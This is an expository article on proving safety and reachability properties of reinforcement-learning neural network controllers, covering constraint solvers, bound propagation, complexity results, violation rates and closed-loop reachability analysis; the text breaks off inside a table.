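# Formal verifiability of neural network controllers trained by reinforcement learning

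## Trained controllers, specifications and verdicts

The formal verifiability of a neural network controller is how readily existing tools can prove that it meets a precisely stated requirement. A controller, usually called a policy in the reinforcement learning literature, is a function that maps a machine's state to an action. In reinforcement learning, a network learns this function by trial and error. It acts in a simulator and receives a numerical reward for each action, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to increase the reward. Networks trained this way steer simulated robots, cars and spacecraft well, but their scores come from a finite number of runs, and a robot can start from infinitely many positions. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call the lack of guarantees a major barrier to deployment, since testing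 alone cannot rule out a rare failure.

A formal proof covers every starting state in a chosen range at once. The proof is about equations that somebody writes down to describe how the machine moves and what the network computes. From these equations, a program tries to derive a stated requirement that something must never happen or must happen in time.

### The closed loop

A small navigation problem makes the parts concrete. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, use it as one of twelve benchmarks in a yearly friendly competition among verification tools. A robot stands on a flat floor, and four numbers make up its state $x = (p_1, p_2, \theta, v)$: two coordinates of position, a heading and a speed. The state changes according to

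$$\dot p_1 = v\cos\theta,\qquad \dot p_2 = v\sin\theta,\qquad \dot\theta = u_1,\qquad \dot v = u_2 .$$

The action consists of two numbers between −1 and 1, where $u_1$ turns the robot and $u_2$ changes its speed. The robot and its equations of motion form the plant, the engineering term for the machine under control. The robot starts at rest, pointing away from its goal, somewhere in a square of side 0.2 centred on the point (3, 3). It has six seconds to reach the goal, a square of side 1 around the origin. An obstacle between the start and the goal covers every point with both coordinates between 1 and 2.

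Every 0.2 seconds, the control period, the controller receives the current state and computes an action, and the plant holds that action until the next reading. With $\pi$ for the controller and $\tau = 0.2$,

$$u(t) = \pi(x(k\tau)) \quad\text{for } k\tau \le t < (k+1)\tau ,$$

so six seconds make 30 decisions. Each action changes the state, and the changed state is the controller's next input, which is why controller and plant together form a closed loop. The robot keeps moving between readings. It could clip a corner of the obstacle and be clear of it again by the next one, so a proof has to cover the moments in between as well.

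The result can depend on whether the model holds the controller's action constant between control steps. For a pendulum benchmark in the same competition, three tools proved that the controller brings the pendulum into a required range of angles within half a second and keeps it there for another half second. A fourth tool, immrax, cannot model this holding and lets the action vary continuously with the state. With the same network but a continuously varying action, Sasaki and colleagues report a run in which the pendulum reaches the range too late.

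The navigation controller receives the complete state, which many robots' controllers do not. *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) studies a wheeled robot that has no map. Its controller receives nine numbers: seven distance readings from laser sensors, the angle to the target and the distance to the target. Such a set of readings is called an observation, and two different places in a building can produce the same observation. A proof about where the robot ends up would therefore also need a model of how places produce readings.

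Both controllers are feed-forward networks, which pass each input through a fixed sequence of layers and keep no memory of earlier inputs. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, usually adds a constant, and applies a nonlinear activation function to the result. The most common activation is the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In a toy network that Amir and colleagues work through by hand, the input (2, 3) produces the weighted sums 20 and −7, ReLU turns these into 20 and 0, and a last weighted sum yields 40. Another activation, tanh, maps any number smoothly into the range between −1 and 1. The navigation controller has two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons each and a tanh at each of its two outputs, which keeps both actions within their limits. It has about 4,600 adjustable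 weights and constants.

### Learning from reward

Training sets those numbers. The quantity that the algorithm tries to raise is the expected return,

$$J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The expectation averages over starting states and over any randomness in the controller and the plant. Amir and colleagues, for instance, gave their robot $3(d_{t-1} - d_t) - 0.001$ at each step, with $d_t$ the distance to the target, plus 1 on arrival and minus 1 for a collision.

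Algorithms differ in how they raise this average. The double deep Q-network (DDQN) suits tasks with a short list of actions, such as forward, left and right. Its network estimates the return that follows each action, and the controller takes the action with the highest estimate. Training moves each estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Because the estimates are noisy, choosing the highest tends to select one that is too high. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) calculates that when $m$ actions have equal true value and the errors are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the overestimate averages $(m-1)/(m+1)$, or one half for three actions. To reduce this bias, DDQN selects the next action with the current network and takes its value from an older copy of that network. *Deep Double Q-learning*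 (2025) notes that this removes only part of the bias.

REINFORCE trains a network that outputs action probabilities, without estimating values. The algorithm draws an action at random from these probabilities, then makes actions that preceded high reward more probable. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) proved that the average weight change is in a direction that increases expected reward.

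Proximal policy optimization (PPO) also adjusts probabilities, but it takes several update steps on each batch of experience and limits how far they can go. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) compute the ratio between an action's new and old probability and remove any gain from pushing that ratio beyond a band, typically 0.8 to 1.2. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that random behaviour scores 0 and the best result 1, the method averaged 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 without it. For continuous actions, the PPO network outputs the mean of a bell curve, and the algorithm draws the action at random from that curve. A proof that treats the controller as a fixed function from state to action therefore applies only when this random sampling is switched off.

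When actions are continuous, as $u_1$ and $u_2$ are, there is no finite list of action values to compare. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) introduced deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which trains two networks. The critic estimates the return of any action in any state. Training adjusts the actor, which is the controller, so that its actions raise the critic's estimate. Random noise on the actions provides exploration during training and is removed afterwards. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) showed that DDPG's critic also overestimates returns. It introduced twin delayed DDPG (TD3), which trains two critics, uses the lower of their estimates and updates the actor less often.

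The objective is an average in every case, and an average can be excellent even when some starting states lead to a crash. The reward used by Amir and colleagues shows how little a rare crash can lower the average. Ignoring discounting, a crash one unit of distance short of the target forfeits 3 in progress reward and 2 in final reward. If this happens from one start in a thousand, the average return falls by 0.005, as much as it would if every run took five extra steps. A controller that crashes this often but saves six steps per run therefore scores higher than a careful one. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, reproduce a starker example by Heger, in which one policy has an expected return of $311 + 2\gamma$ and a worst case of $44 + 2\gamma$, and another earns $310 + 2\gamma$ every time. Maximising the expectation selects the first.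 The risk in Heger's example comes from chance events in the environment, whereas in the navigation problem the equations of motion are deterministic and the risk comes from the starting state.

Training is also not guaranteed to find the controller with the best average reward. Lillicrap and colleagues point out that convergence guarantees no longer hold when a neural network represents the value function. Fujimoto and colleagues note that each update reduces error on a small sample of experience, with no guarantee about the size of errors elsewhere.

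### From reward to specification

A specification puts "for all" where the reward has an average. Let $X_0$ be the initial set, meaning the range of starting states that the proof must cover, $U$ the set of unsafe states and $T$ the horizon, the time span of the proof. The safety specification is

$$\forall x_0 \in X_0,\ \forall t \in [0, T]:\quad x(t) \notin U ,$$

where $x(t)$ is the state that the closed loop reaches at time $t$ from $x_0$. In the navigation problem $X_0$ is the small starting square with heading and speed zero, $U$ contains every state whose position lies in the obstacle, whatever the heading and speed, and $T$ is six seconds. A single bad starting point falsifies the statement, even one that a random draw would hit with probability zero. Marzari and colleagues write the same property without an upper limit on $t$, and such a property calls for a different kind of proof.

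Reaching a goal region $G$ has another logical form:

$$\forall x_0 \in X_0,\ \exists t \in [0, T]:\quad x(t) \in G .$$

A robot that never moves always satisfies the safety specification but fails the specification "reaches the goal by $T$". Extending the horizon makes safety harder to satisfy and reaching the goal easier. A single instant inside the obstacle is enough to refute safety, whereas refuting "reaches the goal by $T$" requires following a run all the way to $T$. The navigation benchmark combines the two specifications but requires the robot to be inside the goal at exactly six seconds, which is stricter than reaching it by then.

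In temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, $\Box$ means "always" and $\Diamond$ means "eventually". *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for continuous signals that attaches a time window to each operator. The requirement to avoid the obstacle for six seconds and reach the goal within that time is then written as $\Box_{[0,6]}\neg U \wedge \Diamond_{[0,6]} G$.

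Much narrower specifications are also common. Amir and colleagues check whether the network ever outputs "forward" when an obstacle blocks the way ahead and a side is free. This check covers a single decision and needs no equations of motion, but it doesn't show where a sequence of individually sensible decisions leads. According to *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026), safety requirements are often easy to state, and the difficulty is in arguing that they hold, which requires reasoning about the controller and environment together over time.

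### Verified, falsified, unknown

A verification tool takes a controller, a specification and, for closed-loop properties, a plant, and returns one of three verdicts. "Verified" means the tool has proved the property for the whole initial set. "Falsified" means it has found a real violation and can report the initial state or input that causes it. For the toy network above, Amir and colleagues test the claim that the output always stays below 7. The input (0, 2) produces 22, so the claim is falsified. "Unknown" means the tool reached neither result within its precision and time limits.

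A method is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. Simulation cannot soundly prove safety, because any number of safe runs leaves other starting states untried. A simulated violation may not be real either, because a simulator only approximates motion. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, first simulates random runs to look for a violation. If it finds one, it recomputes that run with guaranteed error bounds before reporting the property as false.

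A method is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a violation. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. Marzari and colleagues list Marabou, a solver for single-decision checks, as both sound and complete. But the problem it solves is NP-hard, and its worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the network, so even a complete tool can run out of time.

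Most closed-loop tools trade exactness for speed. At each time $t$, they compute an over-approximation $\hat R(t)$, a set that contains every state the closed loop can occupy and usually some that it cannot. If $\hat R(t)$ never intersects $U$, no trajectory enters $U$, which proves safety. If $\hat R(t)$ lies entirely inside $U$ at some time, every trajectory is unsafe. If $\hat R(t)$ overlaps $U$ but never lies entirely inside it, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may contain only states that no trajectory reaches. Splitting the initial set into smaller pieces often reduces the number of such states but takes more computation.

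### Truth and provability

Verifiability depends on whether the property is true of the closed loop and, separately, whether an available tool can prove it. "Verified" means that the property is true and the tool has proved it. "Falsified" means that the property is false, which better tools will not change. "Unknown" leaves open whether the property is true, since a tool can return it for a safe controller whose behavior it cannot enclose tightly enough or for an unsafe one whose violation it has not found.

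The verdict can depend heavily on the tool, as one of the navigation controllers shows. JuliaReach could not verify this controller, which was trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. CORA proved the same specification for the same network in about seven minutes by repeated splitting, and CROWN-Reach did so in just over two minutes after cutting the initial set into 640 pieces. On a benchmark with a four-rotor drone, JuliaReach was again too imprecise to complete a proof that the other two tools completed. It succeeded only after its developers shrank the initial set a hundredfold in each of six dimensions, which made the proof easier without making the drone any safer.

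An "unknown" verdict is therefore evidence of neither danger nor safety, because it depends on the width of the computed sets, the number of splits and the time limit, all of which can change while the controller stays the same. Tools often run simulations alongside the attempted proof. If these find no violation, that is weak evidence that the controller is safe, but it comes from the simulations rather than the verdict. If a tool verifies 60 of 100 controllers, the other 40 may include both falsified and unknown cases, so they can't all be counted as unsafe.

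Sometimes it is not yet clear which kind of "unknown" a tool has returned. In another benchmark from the 2026 competition, a controller trained by reinforcement learning steers one spacecraft towards another under a speed limit that tightens as they approach. Simulations look correct, but CORA and JuliaReach both returned "unknown", and no tool settled the case. In the least favourable corner of the initial set, the craft starts at about 98% of the permitted speed, so a slight over-approximation is enough to cross the limit. JuliaReach found a proof when the range of starting velocities was halved, but whether the controller obeys the limit from the full initial set remains open.

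## Checking one decision of the network

The simplest property that a tool can prove about a controller concerns one pass through its network. Let $N$ be the network, $P$ a range of inputs and $Q$ a set of forbidden outputs. The query is whether a bad input exists:

$$\exists x:\quad x \in P \ \text{ and }\ N(x) \in Q\,?$$

An input that meets both conditions is a counterexample. Most solvers report "SAT" (satisfiable) when one exists and "UNSAT" when none does, so UNSAT means the property is verified.

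For the earlier rule against driving forward into an obstacle, $P$ could contain every observation with a short distance reading ahead and a long one to the left. $Q$ would contain every output in which "forward" scores at least as high as "left" and "right". Linear inequalities describe both sets, and most solvers accept that form. Linear inequalities can also describe requirements on continuous actions. The navigation controller from the previous section ends in a tanh, which is increasing, so requiring $u_1 \le 0.5$ is the same as requiring the weighted sum before the tanh to be at most about 0.549.

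$P$ can also be a small box around a single observation, in which case the property is robustness to sensor noise. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) ran such queries on a network that advises aircraft how to avoid each other. For one test input, they found that the advice changed within a distance of 0.05 and proved that it did not change within 0.025.

### A network small enough to check by hand

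Take a network with one input and two neurons,

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+1),\qquad b = \mathrm{ReLU}(x),\qquad y = a - b,\qquad -1 \le x \le 1,$$

and the claim that $y \le 1.5$. Interval arithmetic is the crudest form of bound propagation, which computes guaranteed output limits by passing input ranges through the network. Since $x+1$ lies in $[0,2]$, so does $a$. Since $x$ lies in $[-1,1]$, $b$ lies in $[0,1]$. The difference is then at least $0-1=-1$ and at most $2-0=2$. The resulting range $[-1,2]$ is sound, but it extends past 1.5, so the claim remains undecided.

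No input produces $y=2$. That would require $a=2$, which happens only at $x=1$, and $b=0$, which happens only when $x\le 0$. Interval arithmetic ignores that both neurons receive the same $x$.

Fixing the state of each neuron recovers this information. A ReLU neuron is active when it passes its weighted sum on unchanged and inactive when it outputs zero. Once every neuron's state is fixed, the whole network reduces to a linear formula. Neuron $a$ is active on the entire range, because $x+1$ is never negative. Neuron $b$ leaves two cases:

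- If $b$ is inactive, then $x \le 0$ and $y = x+1$, which runs from 0 to 1.
- If $b$ is active, then $x \ge 0$ and $y = (x+1)-x = 1$.

The exact range is therefore $[0,1]$, and $y\le 1.5$ holds. However, $n$ neurons can have up to $2^n$ combinations of states, or about $3.4\times10^{38}$ for the 128 hidden neurons of the navigation controller, so a practical solver has to avoid examining most of them.

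### Constraint solving

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear equations and inequalities. Simplex starts from an assignment that may put some variables outside their limits. It then changes the variables, keeping the equations true, until all of them are within their limits or no change can help. Simplex can't handle a ReLU directly, so Katz and colleagues give each neuron two variables, one for the weighted sum going in and one for the value coming out, and temporarily allow values that don't satisfy the ReLU relation between them.

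On the small network, the solver would look for an input with $y \ge 1.5$. Neuron $a$ is always active, so $y = x+1-b$, and at the start the only restriction on $b$ is $b\ge 0$. Simplex can return $x=1$, $b=0$ and $y=2$. This satisfies every linear constraint but violates the ReLU constraint, because an input of 1 should give $b=1$. The solver can repair the neuron by setting $b=1” or by setting $x=0$. Either repair lowers $y$ to 1, below the required 1.5, so simplex has to adjust the values again.

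If a counterexample existed, repairs of this kind might find it without splitting into cases, but none exists here. After five repairs of the same neuron, the implementation splits into two branches, one with the neuron inactive and one with it active. Both branches contradict $y\ge 1.5$, as the hand calculation showed, so the answer is UNSAT.

Reluplex also tightens the limits on variables as it runs, which can make a split unnecessary. For example, $y = x+1-b \ge 1.5$ and $b \ge 0$ imply $x \ge 0.5$. Neuron $b$ must then be active, so $y=1$, which contradicts $y \ge 1.5$ without any splitting. In experiments by Katz and colleagues, splitting on about 10% of the neurons was often enough to determine the state of all the others.

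Those experiments used 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks were trained to reproduce a large table of advisories rather than by trial and error, but they are similar in size to many controllers, with five inputs, five possible advisories and 300 ReLU neurons. Reluplex proved that 42 of the networks never output "clear of conflict" in two kinds of encounter with an intruder directly ahead. The proofs took about 11 hours in total. Checking a property about distant, slow intruders took about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits for 41 networks, and the solver ran out of time on four more. Reluplex also found an error, an input on which one network's advisory differed from the table's. Gurobi, a general-purpose optimiser, solved only three of eight simpler test queries within four hours each, whereas Reluplex solved all eight.

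The implementation used rounded arithmetic for speed. Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding error, but they acknowledge that this does not guarantee that the implementation is sound, even if the method is sound in theory.

Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, is still in use. Much of its running time depends on which split it makes next, since a good choice settles many other neurons. *Learning to Split* (2025) trained a splitting rule with a variant of DDQN, the algorithm from the previous section. With the learned rule, Marabou solved more ACAS Xu queries than with its built-in rules and took less time on average, with the clearest gains on hard queries. A poor splitting rule slows the solver but cannot make a proof wrong, because the solver must still close both branches.

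### Bound propagation and splitting

The other family of solvers computes limits on the output and tightens them until they settle the question. Its best-known member is α,β-CROWN, which Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain for use in control. The tool encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If a neuron's weighted sum $z$ can range from $\ell<0$ to $u>0$, then

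$$\alpha z \ \le\ \mathrm{ReLU}(z)\ \le\ \frac{u\,(z-\ell)}{u-\ell}\qquad\text{for any } \alpha\in[0,1].$$

If the range of $z$ lies entirely on one side of zero, the neuron is already linear and needs no approximation.

The tool then works backwards from the output. For an upper limit on $y$, it replaces each neuron that has a positive weight with its upper line and each neuron that has a negative weight with its lower line. It repeats this layer by layer until only the inputs remain. In the small network, $a$ equals $x+1$ exactly, and $b$ enters with weight −1, so its lower line $\alpha x$ takes its place:

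$$y \ \le\ (x+1) - \alpha x \ =\ 1 + (1-\alpha)x \ \le\ 2-\alpha .$$

With $\alpha=0$ the limit is 2, no better than interval arithmetic. With $\alpha=1$ it is 1, the true maximum, and any $\alpha \ge 0.5$ is enough to prove the claim. Every slope gives a valid limit, so the tool can search for the best one. For the lower limit, the upper line $(x+1)/2$ replaces $b$, which gives $y\ge (x+1)/2\ge 0$. This limit is also exact. The method improves on interval arithmetic because it keeps $x$ in the formula, where its two appearances can cancel.

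In a deeper network, the lines for a later layer depend on the ranges of its weighted sums. The same backward procedure can compute these ranges by treating each neuron in turn as the output. One pass takes about as much computation as a gradient in training.

A single pass rarely gives exact limits for a larger network. If the limits are too loose, the tool cuts the input box in two and computes new limits for each half. It drops any half where the property is proved and cuts the rest again. For the small network, interval arithmetic gives $y\le 1$ on $[-1,0]$ and $y\le 1+w$ on a piece of $[0,1]$ with width $w$. The three pieces $[-1,0]$, $[0,0.5]$ and $[0.5,1]$ therefore prove $y\le 1.5$, but proving $y\le 1.01$ takes 101 pieces. No finite number of pieces proves $y\le 1$, although it is true. Splitting on its own works when a property holds with some margin, and it needs more pieces as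 the margin shrinks.

The amount of computation also rises with the number of inputs. Halving every side of a box with 17 inputs produces 131,072 smaller boxes, so it matters which side the tool cuts. One rule is to cut the longest side. Another is to multiply the length of each side by the size of its coefficient in the linear bound and cut the side with the largest product. Li and colleagues report that a graphics processor can process tens of thousands of boxes at once, which explains much of the method's success.

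A typical run begins with an attack, in which the tool follows gradients from many starting inputs towards a violation. If it finds none, it tries a single pass of bound propagation. If that is inconclusive, it splits the input region into smaller boxes and runs further attacks on them.

Verification is more complicated when the network chooses among several actions. To prove that a robot never selects "forward", the tool must show that "left" or "right" scores higher for every input, though which one does can vary between inputs. The tool can bound the differences "left minus forward" and "right minus forward" directly, and it counts a box of inputs as proved once either difference is certain to be positive throughout the box.

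In their 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues compare current tools on ACAS Xu and on controllers trained by reinforcement learning for tasks such as balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft. Many tools perform about equally on ACAS Xu, but bound propagation consistently outperforms exact solvers on the reinforcement learning controllers as the number of queries grows. α,β-CROWN and ModelVerification.jl are among the tools that scale best. They still recommend constraint solvers for debugging, where the user wants a concrete failing input. All the controllers in this comparison are feed-forward ReLU networks with discrete actions. Networks with memory are harder to verify because their output also depends on an internal state, and nobody has a good general way to tell which internal states can occur.

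### How hard the problem is

The query is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly, but a method that always found one quickly would also solve a large class of problems for which no fast method is known. The proof translates a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle consists of clauses such as "$x_1$ or $x_2$ or not $x_3$", and the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause. With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU can evaluate a clause:

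$$\mathrm{or}(x_1,x_2,x_3) = 1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x_1-x_2-x_3).$$

Each clause equals 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1, and 0 if all are 0. A negated variable $x$ is input as $1-x$. The network adds up its $m$ clauses, and the query is whether the sum can reach $m$.

The inputs of a network are real numbers, so the translation also has to force each of them to be 0 or 1. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) showed that the original method in *Reluplex* failed to do this because it also allowed values in between. Sälzer and Lange repaired the proof with the expression $\mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12-x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12)-\tfrac12$, which is zero only at 0 and 1. They also proved that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

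They argue that the difficulty lies in finding the state of each neuron. Once the correct states are known, the rest is a linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. The whole problem is therefore solvable in polynomial time for networks in which the number of ReLU neurons is below a fixed limit.

NP-completeness concerns how the worst case grows with network size. Unless P = NP, no algorithm is fast on every network, but a particular controller may still be easy to check. Having few inputs also helps. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, note that a network with $d$ inputs and $h$ hidden layers of at most $n$ neurons has on the order of $n^{hd}$ linear regions, the pieces of input space on which it follows a single linear formula. For the navigation controller, with $d=4$, $h=2$ and $n=64$,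 this is $64^8$, or about $2.8\times10^{14}$. That is far fewer than the $3.4\times10^{38}$ conceivable combinations of neuron states, but still too many to list. At the robot's first decision only its two position coordinates vary, so the estimate drops to about 17 million. With 17 sensor inputs, the estimate exceeds the number of combinations, so it doesn't help.

Froese and colleagues also prove that listing the regions is close to the best possible worst-case method, assuming that 3-SAT takes exponential time. Soltanalian (2026) proved in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* that small random changes to every weight do not remove the worst-case hardness, again under a standard assumption, so the hardness does not depend on exact weight values. His theorem covers networks that an adversary designs before the noise is added. He does not claim that trained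 networks are usually hard to verify, and their difficulty has to be measured by experiment.

### Measuring the share of violating inputs

A verdict of "falsified" covers a controller that breaks a rule on one input in a billion as well as one that breaks it on half of them. To tell these apart, Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the violation rate, the share of the input range on which the network breaks the property:

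$$\text{violation rate} = \frac{\mathrm{vol}\{x\in P : N(x)\in Q\}}{\mathrm{vol}(P)} .$$

(Their paper uses "SAT" for a property that holds, the reverse of the usual convention.) Later work also calls this the adversarial rate.

Their tool, ProVe, computes the rate by cutting the input range into boxes and applying interval arithmetic to each. It classifies each box as certainly satisfying the property, certainly violating it, or undecided, and cuts the undecided boxes again. Suppose the small network must keep $y\le 0.6$. It breaks this rule whenever $x>-0.4$, which is 70% of the range. If each round halves every undecided box, the results are as follows.

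| Width of smallest pieces | Certainly safe | Certainly violating | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0% | 75% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| 0.125 | 25% | 68.75% | 6.25% |

After four rounds, the true rate must lie between 68.75% and 75%. Every round leaves an undecided piece containing the boundary at −0.4, so ProVe stops splitting at a minimum width $\epsilon$ that the user chooses. For a wheeled robot, the developers set $\epsilon$ to the precision of the laser sensor. If the remaining undecided pieces are counted as violations, the computed rate may be too high but never too low, so a rate of zero proves that there are no violations.

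When a property compares two actions, ProVe checks whether their score ranges overlap. Even exact ranges can overlap when one action always scores higher. For example, if one action scores $x$ and another scores $x+0.5$ for $x$ in $[0,1]$, their ranges are $[0,1]$ and $[0.5,1.5]$. If the input is cut into pieces narrower than 0.5, the ranges no longer overlap within any piece. The pieces are independent, so a graphics processor can check many in parallel. On 15 standard ACAS Xu properties, ProVe took about 19 minutes in total, compared with about seven hours for Neurify, an earlier bound-propagation tool, although ProVe was slower on some easy properties.

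Counting exactly how many inputs violate a property is harder than finding one counterexample. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that the counting problem is #P-complete, which places it among the hardest counting problems whose individual solutions are easy to check. Approximate methods give up certainty for speed. Counting-ProVe repeatedly halves the input range, measures the violations in one small part and scales the result up, with a probabilistic guarantee on the error. It estimates poorly when the violation rate is below about 1%, so Corsi and colleagues switch to a formal tool in those cases. On an aircraft benchmark in the survey by Marzari and colleagues, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map the unsafe region, while a sampling-based version of ProVe recovered about 90% of it in 0.65 seconds.

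The violation rate measures volume, but a controller does not visit all parts of its input range equally often. Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli describe the rate as an upper bound on the probability of failure in operation. The definition does not ensure this, and their only support is one pole-balancing example in which the controller rarely visited the violating states. If violating states made up 0.1% of the range and a controller spent most of its time in them, it would fail far more than 0.1% of the time.

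### From single decisions to collisions

A controller can pass every check of a single decision and still cause a crash. Suppose the navigation robot must never accelerate when an obstacle is less than 1 unit ahead. The robot approaches an obstacle at speed 2, and its brakes can reduce its speed by at most 1 per second, so it needs 2 units of distance to stop. Even if it brakes as hard as it can from the moment the rule applies, it hits the obstacle at a speed of about 1.4. The robot obeys the rule at every step, but an earlier decision, made before the rule applied, had already made the crash unavoidable.

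A better rule would make the braking distance depend on speed and allow for the distance covered before the next sensor reading. Somebody would have to derive it from the equations of motion.

A list of rules can also miss wrong decisions. Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli estimated a collision rate of 0.56% for a model that satisfied all 15 standard ACAS properties. They compared the model's actions with the correct ones in a dataset of dangerous encounters and did not simulate whole flights, so the figure is good evidence that the 15 properties miss some wrong actions, but weaker evidence of how often aircraft would collide. Katz and colleagues likewise left open whether following the verified advisories keeps aircraft apart.

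In some environments, checking single decisions is enough to rule out collisions. Corsi and colleagues built a grid world in which sensors report an obstacle in any neighbouring cell and each action moves the controller exactly one cell. The controller can collide only by moving into a cell that the sensors have just reported as occupied. A finite list of properties covers every such move, so a violation rate of zero means the controller will never collide. Single-decision checks are not enough for their wheeled robot, because it sees only part of its surroundings and chooses its speeds from a continuous range. Whether an action is safe therefore depends on where the robot will be several steps later.

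## Following all trajectories for a fixed time

The navigation robot's thirty consecutive decisions, and its motion between them, determine whether it hits the obstacle. Reachability analysis covers every possible run at once by computing a set that contains every state the closed loop can occupy and moving that set forward one control period at a time. This requires equations for the plant or, as Marzari and colleagues note, at least a conservative approximation of how it moves.

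### The loop

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *POLAR-Express*, set out the scheme that most tools follow. Let $\hat R_0$ be the initial set. For each control period $k = 0, 1, \dots, K-1$, the tool carries out four steps:

1. Bound the network's output over $\hat R_k$. This gives a set $A_k$ that contains every action the controller can choose from those states.
2. Enclose the plant's motion from time $k\tau$ to $(k+1)\tau$, for every state in $\hat R_k$ and every action in $A_k$. This enclosure, called a flowpipe, also covers the moments between readings.
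3. Compare the flowpipe with the unsafe set. If they overlap, the attempt has failed at the current precision.
4. Take the flowpipe's states at time $(k+1)\tau$ as $\hat R_{k+1}$ and continue.

If no flowpipe touches the unsafe set, the controller is safe up to the horizon. If $\hat R_K$ also lies inside the goal, every run ends there, as the navigation benchmark requires. The argument is sound because each step starts from a set that contains all the reachable states and produces a set that contains all their successors. However, each step also carries forward any unreachable states in $\hat R_k$ and adds more.

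Both actions lie between −1 and 1 whatever the network computes, so a robot starting from rest can reach a speed of at most 0.2 and move at most 0.02 units in the first control period of 0.2 seconds. The first flowpipe is therefore hardly larger than the starting square. Over six seconds, the same limits allow a speed of 6 and a distance of 18 units. That is far too loose to prove anything, so a proof has to use bounds on what the network does in each state.

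To bound the plant's motion, the tool can treat the held action as an extra state variable whose rate of change is zero. It then approximates the motion by a polynomial in time and adds an interval guaranteed to contain the approximation error.

### How a lost link makes the error grow

Consider a plant with a single state, which changes at rate $u$, and a controller that reads the state once a second:

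$$x_{k+1} = x_k + u_k,\qquad u_k = -0.5\,x_k,\qquad x_0\in[-1,1].$$

Substituting the controller into the plant gives $x_{k+1} = 0.5\,x_k$. The true set therefore halves at every step and is about ±0.001 after ten steps.

Now suppose that a tool passes only ranges between the network and the plant. From $x\in[-1,1]$, it correctly finds $u\in[-0.5,0.5]$. Adding the two ranges gives $[-1.5,1.5]$. The upper end would require $x=1$ and $u=0.5$ together, but the controller outputs 0.5 only when $x=-1$. The computed set grows by a factor of 1.5 at every step for the same reason. After ten steps it reaches about ±58 and is $3^{10}$, or 59,049, times as wide as the true set.

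A better verifier for the network alone would not help, because the range for $u$ was already exact. The error arises when the tool combines every state with every action. It disappears if the tool bounds $u$ by linear functions of $x$:

$$\underline{w}\,x+\underline{b}\ \le\ u\ \le\ \overline{w}\,x+\overline{b}.$$

The backward bound propagation described in the previous section produces such functions just before it inserts the input range. For this controller both bounds are $-0.5x$, so $x+u$ becomes $0.5x$ and the computed set is exact.

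A real network usually leaves a gap between the two bounds. If they are $-0.5x\pm0.05$, a set of half-width $r$ becomes one of half-width $0.5r+0.05$ after each step. After ten steps, the computed set is about ±0.10. This is a hundred times wider than the true set if the controller is in fact $-0.5x$, but it is small enough for many proofs. With separate ranges, the same gap produces a set of about ±63.

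Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, compared the two approaches on a double integrator, a mass whose acceleration the controller sets. The network had two hidden layers of five neurons. He measured error as the area of the computed box divided by that of the smallest box around simulated states, minus one. A method that analysed network and plant separately had an error of 654,556 and took 0.023 seconds, while one that used linear bounds on the action had an error of 1,590 and took 0.017 seconds.

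The gap also depends on the size of the set. For a smooth controller, the error of a linear approximation grows roughly with the square of the set's width. Suppose the gap in the example is $\pm0.6r^2$, so that

$$r_{k+1} = 0.5\,r_k + 0.6\,r_k^2 .$$

Starting from $r=1$, the half-width grows to 1.10, 1.28 and 1.61, and then ever faster, while starting from $r=0.5$ it shrinks to 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20. It shrinks from any start below about 0.83, because there the controller pulls states together faster than the approximation spreads them. Above that threshold, the computed set keeps growing even though every real trajectory may be converging. This is one reason why a proof that fails for one initial set can succeed quickly for a slightly smaller one.

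### Set shapes

The way a tool stores its sets determines how much of the link between state and action it keeps. Adding a quadratic term to the controller, $u=-0.5x+0.1x^2$, shows the differences. From $x\in[-1,1]$, the true next states run from −0.4 to 0.6.

| Shape | Stored action | Next state | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
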